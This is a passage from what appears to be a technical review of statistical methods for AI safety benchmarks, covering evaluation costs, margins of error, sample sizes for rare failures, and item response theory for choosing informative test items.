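How much this saves depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 18 of the 300 responses, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Without the judge, people would have to label about 550 responses to be as precise, so the correction cuts human labels by almost half, and the judge costs as little as $1.30. But if they disagreed on more than about 11% of the responses, this simple correction would be less precise than using the 300 human labels alone.

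The sample has to be random. If people review only the responses that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong unless the calculation allows for how those responses were chosen. A judge may also score some models more leniently than others, so a comparison needs a sample from each model. At 300 labels each, 29 models would require 8,700 labels and 290 hours of work, or $8,700 at the assumed wage. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 on the responses from 29 models.

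### Agent tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task, and each step uses tokens that cost money. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts, using nine models and nine benchmarks. That is about $1.84 per attempt, or about 90 times the maximum price of an Opus 5.5 response in the text example. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt.

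*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in API fees to test one agent on a selection of these benchmarks. The total was $46,000 for 242 runs, each testing one agent on one benchmark. This total comes from the leaderboard's own data after the leaderboard had added more runs, although Hugging Face calls it an independent reproduction of the $40,000 figure. The two totals are therefore weak evidence of what another group would pay.

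The cost of a single benchmark also varies greatly:

| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

These figures come from Hugging Face. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports similar amounts for other software benchmarks. It puts one pass of the full SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and one pass of SWE-bench Multimodal at more than $2,200 with the most expensive model. A development cycle can include dozens of such passes.

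Much of the variation in cost comes from the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and selects its input at each step. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A price for testing a model therefore means little without the name of the scaffold. Caching lowers the cost when an agent resends the same instructions and history at every step. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal input price for text that Opus 5.5 has recently processed.

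A small pilot can misjudge the cost of a full run because some tasks need many more attempts and corrections than others. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cautions that costs sampled from part of a benchmark may not match the cost of the whole. A pilot should at least include some of the longest tasks, and the evaluator should set a spending limit before the full run.

A low spending limit can distort the result, though. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in March 2026 that evaluations with modest limits on computation understate what models can do in cyberattack tasks. If an evaluation is meant to show that an agent lacks a dangerous ability, stopping the agent early to save money makes the evidence much weaker.

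Single runs are also unreliable. Hugging Face cites a success rate on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, that falls from 60% on one attempt to 25% when the agent must succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole leaderboard study eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

All of these benchmarks measure ability rather than safety. Safety tests for agents may cost less, because an agent that refuses a harmful task at the first step uses few tokens. Agents that refuse less often will then cost more to test.

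### Reporting each kind of cost

A claim such as "90% cheaper" may refer to items, tokens, money or human work, and a method that reduces one may not reduce the others. Ling and colleagues recommend reporting item count, model calls, judge calls, human review and elapsed time separately. Adding hours of human work to API fees requires a stated wage, and readers with different wages or prices should be able to recalculate the total.

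The correction with 300 human labels needs about 95% fewer labels than a full human review, but the evaluator still has to generate and judge every response. Spagliardi and colleagues assume that cost falls in proportion to the number of items, which is true only if the remaining items need about as many tokens as the ones removed.

Elapsed time can even rise when the number of items falls. If each response takes ten seconds to generate and judge, 5,694 items take less than ten minutes with 100 parallel requests. An adaptive test uses each result to select the next item, so it must run items one at a time, and 50 items take more than eight minutes. Faster results also cost more. Anthropic takes 50% off for batch processing, which returns results later, and charges double for a fast mode of Opus 5.5. The same 5.8 million output tokens can cost $58 in a batch, $117 at the standard rate or $233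 in fast mode.

A cost statement for the text example, with Haiku 5.5 as judge and the human correction, could look like this:

| Resource | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from Opus 5.5 | 5,694, with 1.1 million input tokens and up to 5.8 million output tokens | Up to $121 |
| Judge calls to Haiku 5.5 | 5,694 | About $1.30 |
| Human labels | 300, at two minutes each | $300 |
| Elapsed time | About 10 minutes of computing and 10 hours of review | |

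The total is about $422, and human labor accounts for 71% of it. Cutting the benchmark to a tenth of its items while keeping the 300 labels would save only about $110, or roughly a quarter of the total.

For a shortened test, Ling and colleagues also count costs before and between runs. The total for K models is the cost of building the test, keeping it up to date, and running it K times. Building it can include collecting full results from many calibration models, which is worthwhile only if enough later runs use the test. The cost of each run includes any human audit and any return to the full benchmark when the short test can't separate two close models. Papers that reuse public results often have no building cost of their own, so they should state whether their savings account for what someone else paid to collect those results.

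## Deciding how many items the question needs

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to draw items at random, which requires no earlier results and no knowledge of the items. Ling and colleagues caution that small random subsets can vary a lot, but random sampling can still perform about as well as methods that rely on older models' results when the new models are much stronger. It also has simple error formulas, which the evaluator can use to calculate how many items a question needs.

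### The error of a single score

Suppose a model would pass a share p of all prompts of the kind the benchmark contains. Its score on n randomly drawn items will differ somewhat from p by chance. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a model with p = 0.9, the errors are:

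| Items | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | ±5.9 points |
| 400 (the size of HarmBench) | 0.015 | ±2.9 points |
| 5,694 (the size of AIR-Bench 2024) | 0.004 | ±0.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Going from 400 items to 5,694 costs about 14 times as much and narrows the margin by only two percentage points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out these methods for language models, and most later work builds on it. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a larger, imaginary set of possible questions, so even a score on the full benchmark has a standard error. Someone who only wants to estimate the full benchmark's score from a subset can multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of items in the subset and N is the number in the full benchmark. This lowers the error only slightly for 400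 of 5,694 items, from 0.0150 to 0.0145, but for half the benchmark it lowers the error from 0.0056 to 0.0040.

The 1.96 rule works poorly for small sets and near-perfect scores, both of which are common in safety benchmarks. If a model passes every item, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 items and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes. For a model that passes 16 of 18 items, the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 97%, while the simple formula gives an upper limit of 103%.

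Part of the error comes from the model, which may respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt. A single response matched the majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95%. Averaging several responses per item removes some noise, but adding items usually removes more. In an example from Miller with evenly spread item difficulty, a second response to every item cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Doubling the number of items instead would cost about the same and cut the variance by half. Repeating items makes the most sense when the evaluator has run out of suitable new ones.

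### Comparing two models

When two models respond to the same items, they tend to fail many of the same ones. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so the difference between them is more stable than either score. For two models with similar pass rates, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error of the difference = √(2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / n)

For two models that both score near 0.9, estimating the difference between their scores with a 95% margin of ±2 points takes about 1,730 items if their results across items are uncorrelated (r = 0) and about 865 if r = 0.5.

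A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable first guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference in scores is usually close to p(1 − p)/n, which is what the formula gives for r = 0.5. But all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, so an evaluator should check the correlation on safety results.

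Checking whether one model's lead over another could be chance takes only their two rows of the response matrix. When items are scored 0 or 1 and the difference is small, its standard error is approximately √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which the two models' results differ and n is the number of items. Suppose that on a 1,000-item benchmark, model A passes 50 items that model B fails, and B passes 40 that A fails. Model A leads by one percentage point, and the standard error is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.95 points. The margin of error is ±1.9 points, so the lead could easily be chance. A reader who has only the two published scores can't do this calculation and has to use the wider margin for independent results.

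A margin of ±2 points doesn't guarantee that a test will detect a gap of two points. If the true gap is exactly that size, a test with 865 items will detect it only about half the time. Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detection is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per item / gap²

Detecting a gap of 0.02 when the variance is 0.09 takes about 1,770 items. In Miller's example, a gap of 0.03 requires 969.

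A benchmark is less likely to have enough items when failures are uncommon. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the chance that each of eight evaluation suites would detect a drop in harmful responses from 1% in one model to 0.5% in another. With 400 items, the size of HarmBench, the chance is about 19%. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur treats the two models' results as independent, but a correlation of 0.5 between them would cut the number of prompts by almost half.

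Ranking many models can take far fewer items if their scores are spread out. The correlation between measured and true scores is approximately s/√(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is the standard error of a measured score. The 22 models that Zeng and colleagues tested on AIR-Bench refused between 15% and 89% of prompts. If models were spread evenly over that range, about 70 random items would give a correlation of 0.97. If they were spread evenly between 90% and 100%, the same correlation would take about 890 items, or about 450 if the models' results on the same items correlate at 0.5.

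Even with such a high correlation, the order of models with similar scores remains uncertain. Spagliardi and colleagues had AIR-Bench results for 82 models. If those models were spread evenly over the same range, neighbouring models would be 0.9 points apart. In the middle of the range, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about ±1.3 points on all 5,694 items, even with r = 0.5. The full benchmark therefore can't reliably order neighbouring models either, so swapping them shouldn't count against a shortened test.

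### Profiles by category

A model's score on an 18-item category has a standard error of up to 12 points. The difference between one model's scores on two such categories has a 95% margin of error of up to ±33 points. Pairing doesn't reduce this margin, because the two categories contain different items. Most differences between narrow categories are therefore noise, but a gap as wide as Claude 3 Sonnet's on automated decisions is not.

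Testing every category also produces false alarms. If two models are equally safe, testing all 314 categories at the usual 5% level will still produce a "significant" difference in about 16 of them.

When a benchmark has only a few prompts per category, a difference between categories may come from those particular prompts, even if many models show it. Many of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested refused requests for hate speech about genetic information less often than those about age. All the models got the same few prompts, though, and the ones about genetic information may be milder. Testing another 20 models on the same prompts wouldn't show whether that explains the difference, but adding another 50 prompts might.

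Scores for broader categories are more reliable. The 45 third-level categories in AIR-Bench average about 127 items each, so the margin of error is at most ±9 points if the items are independent.

### Reworded prompts

Many of those items are rewordings of the same base prompts, so they are not independent. If every base prompt has two rewordings, AIR-Bench's 5,694 items come from 1,898 base prompts.

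The standard correction comes from survey research. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the number of versions of each base prompt, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same prompt. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent items. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for AIR-Bench is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The 18 items in a category then count as nine independent items, which raises the largest standard error from 0.12 to 0.17. The whole benchmark counts as 2,847.

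The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and measurements from other fields vary widely. For MGSM, a mathematics test that contains each problem in ten languages, Miller found that the true standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its design effect is about 40, which widens the margin on a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

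Adding rewordings soon does little to increase the number of independent items. SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, plus 20 rewordings of each, make 9,240 items. With a ρ of 0.5, these count as only 840 independent items, and further rewordings could not raise the count above 880. Rewordings still help show which wordings weaken a model's refusals.

An evaluator can allow for the dependence without estimating ρ. If every base prompt has the same number of versions, the evaluator can average the results for each base prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. This gives the same result as Miller's formula for grouped questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly draws random samples of questions, each with all its paraphrases. Neither method is reliable for a single AIR-Bench category, which has only about six base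 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula for grouped questions also gives intervals that are too narrow in small datasets.

Repeated responses to one prompt need the same care. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

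### Rare failures

If a model fails a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. When a test of n prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 straight passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

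A perfect result on AIR-Bench would give an upper bound of about 0.05% on the failure rate if all 5,694 items were independent. Counting only the 1,898 base prompts gives a bound of 0.16%, which is safer because it holds however strongly the versions of each prompt are related.

A perfect result can be strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails 0.5% of such requests is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that fails 1%. But a model that fails 0.1% still has a 59% chance of passing them all. Lowering that chance below 5% takes 2,995 requests, or about 30,000 if the model fails 0.01%.

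At the prices in the previous section, 30,000 responses from Claude Opus 5.5 would cost at most about $620. Writing 30,000 different requests would be much harder. The judge's errors also matter more when failures are this rare. If the judge misses one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are flagged rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. People can review the few responses the judge flags, but to find the failures it missed, they also have to check responses it passed.

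The bound covers only the kind of prompt the evaluator sampled. Kaur points out that a perfect result on blunt requests, for example, sets no limit on failures with disguised requests unless there is reason to think the two are related. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.06 between them and the real queries.

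That comparison covers ordinary users. Attackers' prompts may be closer to those in the benchmarks, but attackers search for a prompt that works and then reuse it, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 random prompts may offer little protection against them.

### Estimating a very low failure rate

A developer may need to know the failure rate itself, not just an upper bound. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 (99.999% reliability, or "five nines") with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million random prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose using fewer prompts by sampling more often where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

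The tests used mathematical word problems with blanks for names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were heavily concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about juggling, about 82% of the failures of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b occurred in versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

The procedure first fills the blanks at random and records which values appear in the failures. It then draws those values more often and repeats this for ten rounds. In the final estimate, a failure on a version that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts as a tenth of a failure. Between 10% and 50% of the draws stay fully random, which prevents a single unusual failure from receiving an enormous weight.

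In the best case, the procedure needed 156 times fewer prompts than random sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction was less than 18-fold for every other combination of model and problem, and a few saw almost none. The estimates did separate models that looked equally good. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were both more than 99.9% accurate, but gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%.

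Kim and colleagues didn't test the method on safety prompts, where it may work less well. A safety version would need prompts with replaceable parts, such as the type of harm, the supposed speaker and the language. They also counted a failure only when most of several responses were wrong, but a single harmful response may be serious. They expect smaller gains when single responses are scored, because those failures are less predictable. If the early rounds find no failures, they can't guide the later search.

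Two later methods address some of these problems. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, monitor a response as the model writes it and devote more of the budget to partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. The method improved on random sampling in safety-related tasks, but it uses the model's internal activations, which outside users of a commercial model usually can't see. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates that mostly agreed with direct counts down to a few failures per 100,000. But the estimates were far too low or far too high when the sampled failures included few of the kinds that the tested model produced. Evaluators should therefore try any of these methods first on a failure common enough to count directly.

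### Item numbers for each question

The numbers below are for random, independent items. A benchmark with reworded prompts needs more items, roughly in proportion to its design effect. Choosing items that separate models well can reduce the number needed to rank them, but those items are a poor basis for bounding the rate of rare failures.

| Question | Precision | Independent items |
|---|---|---|
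| Order of models with scores from 0.15 to 0.89 | Correlation of 0.97 with the true scores | About 70 |
| Order of models with scores from 0.90 to 1.00 | Correlation of 0.97 with the true scores | About 450 to 890 |
| Safer of two models near 0.9 | 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap | About 1,770 if results correlate at 0.5; 3,530 if independent |
| Score of one model near 0.9 | ±3 points | About 385 |
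| Score of one model near 0.9 | ±1 point | About 3,460 |
| Profile by category | ±10 points or better in each category | About 100 per category, or 4,500 for 45 categories |
| Rare failure | Upper bound of one in 1,000 | About 3,000, with no failures |
| Rare failure | Upper bound of one in 10,000 | About 30,000, with no failures |

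## Measuring how well each item separates models

Random sampling selects items without regard to how well they separate models. An evaluator who has a response matrix from earlier models can measure this for each item, and the simplest measures can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

### Pass share, variance and correlation

If a share p of the models pass an item, the item's variance is p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the models pass, and zero when all or none do. It is proportional to the number of pairs of models the item separates, meaning that one model passes and the other fails. An item that 38 of 77 models pass separates 1,482 of the 2,926 pairs, while an item that 76 models pass separates only 76 pairs.

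Variance doesn't show whether the safer models are the ones that pass. The usual check is the correlation between an item's results and the models' total scores. Each total includes the item itself, which raises the correlation, so it is better to correlate the item with the score on all the other items. These are the figures for the invented matrix in the first section:

| Item | Share passing | Variance | Correlation with total | Correlation with the other items |
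|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0 | None | None |

Item 3 has a weak positive correlation with the total score, but a negative one when the item is left out of the total. This is because only model D fails it, and D does slightly better than average on the other five items. In a benchmark with thousands of items, one item barely changes the total, so the correlation is almost the same whether or not the item is included.

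Researchers set very different cutoffs for these statistics. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, dropped items that more than 95% of models passed and items with a correlation below 0.1. They worked with general benchmarks, and on a saturated safety benchmark the 95% rule would probably remove most items. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped only items with a variance of 0.01 or less. With at most 82 models, this removes only items on which all models got the same result, because a single failure gives a variance of at least 0.012.

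Both statistics give one number for the whole group of models, although an item may separate weak models well and strong models not at all. No cutoff can fix this, but item response theory (IRT) addresses it by fitting a curve to each item.

### The two-parameter model and Fisher information

The two-parameter logistic model gives the chance P that a model passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

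Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the item's discrimination, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. Ability means the model's tendency to give responses that score well on the benchmark. The ability scale has no natural units, so researchers usually set the average across models near 0 and the standard deviation to about 1.

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes as ability rises or falls from that point. For an item with difficulty 0, raising ability from 0 to 0.5 increases the chance of passing to 73% if discrimination is 2, but only to 56% if it is 0.5.

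Fisher information measures how much one response narrows the estimate of ability:

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

The formula compares signal with noise. The signal is the slope of the curve, aP(1 − P), which shows how strongly the chance of passing depends on ability. The noise is the variance of a single response, P(1 − P). Information is the squared slope divided by the variance, which simplifies to the formula above.

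Three items show how much the result depends on the model taking the test:

| Item | Chance of passing at ability 0 | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 2, difficulty 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination 0.5, difficulty 0 | 50% | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Discrimination 2, difficulty 3 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 1.0 |

For a model of ability 0, one item with discrimination 2 and difficulty 0 gives as much information as sixteen items with discrimination 0.5 and the same difficulty. The item with discrimination 2 and difficulty 3 gives only about a hundredth as much, because the model almost always fails it. At ability 3, that item gives about a hundred times as much information as the one with discrimination 2 and difficulty 0. The item with discrimination 0.5 never gives much information, but the amount falls by a smaller proportion as ability moves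 away from the item's difficulty.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Four items with information 1.0 each give a standard error of 0.5, and a hundred give 0.1. This assumes that once ability is known, a model's result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Reworded versions of the same prompt probably break that assumption, so the formula overstates how much they contribute.

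Under the two-parameter model, if all models are tested on the same items, a model's estimated ability depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items it passes. Passing a difficult item therefore adds no more to this sum than passing an easy item with the same discrimination. If all items have equal discrimination, ranking models by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by safety score.

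### The two main safety studies

Most of the evidence on safety items comes from two studies. Spagliardi and colleagues first released theirs in June 2026, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released theirs in August. Two of the four researchers on the second study work at the UK AI Security Institute.

Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models, for a total of about 950,000 responses. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark. To test shortened versions, they held out 10 randomly chosen models, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and checked the ranking of the 10. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 such splits. The fitting and selection took one to two hours on ordinary processors, so they require little computation once the responses exist.

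Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 192 models with 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Their eight benchmarks had 5,255 items in total before cleaning. Five test whether models refuse harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB, which disguises harmful requests in literary and other styles. The other three are OR-Bench-Hard for over-refusal, Health-ORSC for borderline health questions, and TruthfulQA for truthful answers. They also fitted each benchmark separately and tested their selections on a random quarter of the models in each of 20 splits.

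HarmBench is the only benchmark in both studies. Spagliardi and colleagues used all 400 items with HELM Safety's two judges, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 items and used one judge. The larger study has more than twice as many models per item, which affects how reliable its estimates are. It also covers over-refusal, which the smaller study doesn't, but only the smaller study has results for AIR-Bench 2024.

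### How much discrimination varies

Choosing items can only help if some are much more informative than others. Spagliardi and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their average:

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 |
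| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 |

The three benchmarks at the top have many items with low discrimination and a few with very high discrimination. Discrimination varies less across the items in SimpleSafetyTests. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so an item with three times the average discrimination can give nine times as much information as an average one.

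Spagliardi and colleagues propose the coefficient as a rule of thumb for whether selecting items will beat random sampling, but it is a weak guide on their own data. Selection clearly beat random sampling on SimpleSafetyTests, which has the lowest spread. HarmBench has more spread, but random samples did just as well as selected items. On SafetyBench, which has one of the highest coefficients, selection helped only in very short tests.

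The discrimination coefficient is an imperfect guide to how well an item separates models, partly because it ignores difficulty. An item can discriminate sharply at an ability level where there are no models, and then it contributes almost no information. Total information at the abilities of the actual models would be a better guide. The coefficients are also estimated with error. The two highest come from the benchmarks with only 29 models, so part of the apparent spread may be noise.

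### Fitting many items with few models

A two-parameter model of AIR-Bench has 11,388 item parameters, estimated from about 467,000 responses. The two parameters of any one item depend mainly on 82 of those responses, one per model, each scored zero or one. Tests for people typically have thousands of test-takers. Li, Tang and colleagues used between 3,467 and 4,680 language models to estimate the item parameters of each general benchmark, far more than either safety study used.

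With so few responses, maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, can produce infinite estimates. It picks the parameters under which the observed results are most probable. Suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the two stronger ones pass an item with difficulty 0. The probability of this result is 26% if the item's discrimination is 1, 48% if it is 2 and 99% if it is 10. The probability keeps rising as discrimination increases, so no finite estimate maximizes it.

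An item can perfectly separate stronger models from weaker ones by chance, especially in a saturated benchmark. For example, if only one model fails an item and that model is the weakest, the split is perfect. An evaluator who ranks items by estimated discrimination would then put such items first. Difficulty estimates can also diverge to infinity when nearly every model passes or fails an item.

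The remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Both safety studies used a log-normal prior for discrimination, which allows only positive values and makes very large ones unlikely. Spagliardi and colleagues used one with a median of 1. With that prior, the most probable discrimination in the four-model example is about 0.9, whereas the estimate from the data alone would be infinite. The prior has less influence on the estimate when there are more models.

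Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much their priors helped. They divided the models at random into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. They then measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other half, and averaged the results over ten such splits:

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Discrimination retained with priors |
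|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent quality of the best items was due to which models happened to be in the first half. With priors, the loss is smaller but still considerable. Keeping 68% of the discrimination means keeping only about 46% of the estimated information, because information depends on the square of discrimination.

The improvement from 28% to 68% also overstates the benefit somewhat. A prior pulls all estimates toward the same value, so the two halves would agree better even if the selected items were no better than before. An extremely strong prior would give almost perfect agreement however well or poorly the items separate models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which makes this less of a concern. A more direct test would compare the selected items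 with randomly chosen ones in the second half.

Each half had fewer than 100 models, about as many as Spagliardi and colleagues had for four of their six benchmarks. Estimates from the 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP are probably even less stable. Spagliardi and colleagues checked that the fitted curves reproduced each item's pass rate, with a typical error between 0.008 and 0.038. But they acknowledge that they used the same models for the fit and the check. A curve with two adjustable parameters can also easily match one pass rate, so the check provides little evidence that the discriminations are right.

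### Why two parameters

The two-parameter model is a compromise between simpler and more complex versions. The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing, such as the chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer, and the four-parameter model also adds a maximum below 100%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all four versions to each of their eight benchmarks. Standard significance tests rejected equal discrimination on each one. The three-parameter version was better only on HarmBench by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs fit against the number of parameters. This may be because a lenient judge passes some responses however unsafe the model is. The four-parameter version was never better, and its fits often failed to converge properly.

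The case against the one-parameter version is less clear. With 170 models, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes each extra parameter by about 5.1, compared with 2 for AIC. By BIC, the one-parameter version was better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discount this result because the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. But with so few models, chance would spread out the estimates even if the true values were much closer together.

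Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tested the same choice on 22 datasets, including AIR-Bench, covering 172 language models and 217,268 questions. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted one-, two- and three-parameter IRT models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. The two- and three-parameter versions predicted no better than the one-parameter version, probably because there were too few language models to estimate the extra parameters well.

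Predicting hidden responses is the more convincing test, although most of these datasets measure capability rather than safety. Together, the results support using two parameters per item, with sensible priors, when an evaluator has data from about a hundred models or more. With around 30 models, the one-parameter version is a safer starting point. An item's information then depends only on how close its difficulty is to the model's ability, so selecting items for a typical model is much like choosing those with the highest variance. An evaluator with enough data can hide some responses and check which version predicts them better.

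### Items that weaker models pass more often

An item has negative discrimination if a model's chance of passing it falls as the model's ability rises. Li, Tang and colleagues reported this for 3% to 6% of items in five general benchmarks and attributed it to annotation errors, such as a wrong answer key. That explanation is plausible for questions with one correct answer, because strong models pick the right option and are scored as wrong.

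Safety items can have negative discrimination for other reasons. A judge may misclassify careful refusals as harmful help, or an evaluator may have scored some items in the wrong direction. A weak model may also pass because it can't do the task, as Mistral-7B did with SORRY-Bench's requests in cipher, while a more capable model could decode them and might comply.

A sound item can still have negative discrimination if it measures something that conflicts with the rest of the benchmark. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single ability to all eight benchmarks, the OR-Bench-Hard items discriminated in the opposite direction from those in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because of the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Deleting the OR-Bench-Hard items as faulty would remove the over-refusal test from the suite, so it makes more sense to score over-refusal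 separately.

The priors in both safety studies hide this problem. A log-normal prior rules out negative discrimination, so a reversed item will appear to have a discrimination close to zero. Evaluators should therefore calculate each item's simple correlation with the other items before fitting a model.

Chance also produces some negative correlations. With 77 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.11. An item whose true correlation is 0.1 would come out negative about one time in five with 77 models, and about three times in ten with 29. A slightly negative value is therefore no reason to delete an item. If the correlation is more than two standard errors below zero, someone should read the prompt and a few of the responses, starting with those from the best models that failed the item.

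### Models near the maximum score

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT can still separate models whose safety scores are clustered near 1. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by almost five units in estimated ability.

The safety scores already separate those two models. On 1,000 items, one model failed 43 times and the other once, a difference far too large to be chance. The gap looks small on the original scale only because that scale ends at 1. Converting the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of almost four units. This conversion uses only the two totals, so most of the widening doesn't require IRT.

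Stretching the scale also makes the errors larger. Near the maximum, P is close to 1, so P(1 − P) is roughly 1 − P, the chance of failing. The total information is then about a² times the expected number of failures, however many items the model passes. If every item had a discrimination of 1, a model with 43 expected failures would have a standard error of about 0.15. A model with one expected failure would have a standard error of about 1, for a margin of roughly ±2 units.

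The top of the range also depends on the prior for ability, which pulls extreme estimates toward 0. If every discrimination is again 1, the formula that Spagliardi and colleagues used implies about seven expected failures for a model with an estimated ability of 6.06 and one actual failure. Without the prior, the same data would give an ability of about 8, and a model with no failures would have no finite estimate.

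Counting failures shows how many groups of models the data can tell apart. With 1,000 items, only about five levels between 0 and 50 failures differ significantly from one another, so the data can separate the 67 models into about five groups. On HarmBench, which has 400 items, 19 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and the data can distinguish about three levels in that range.

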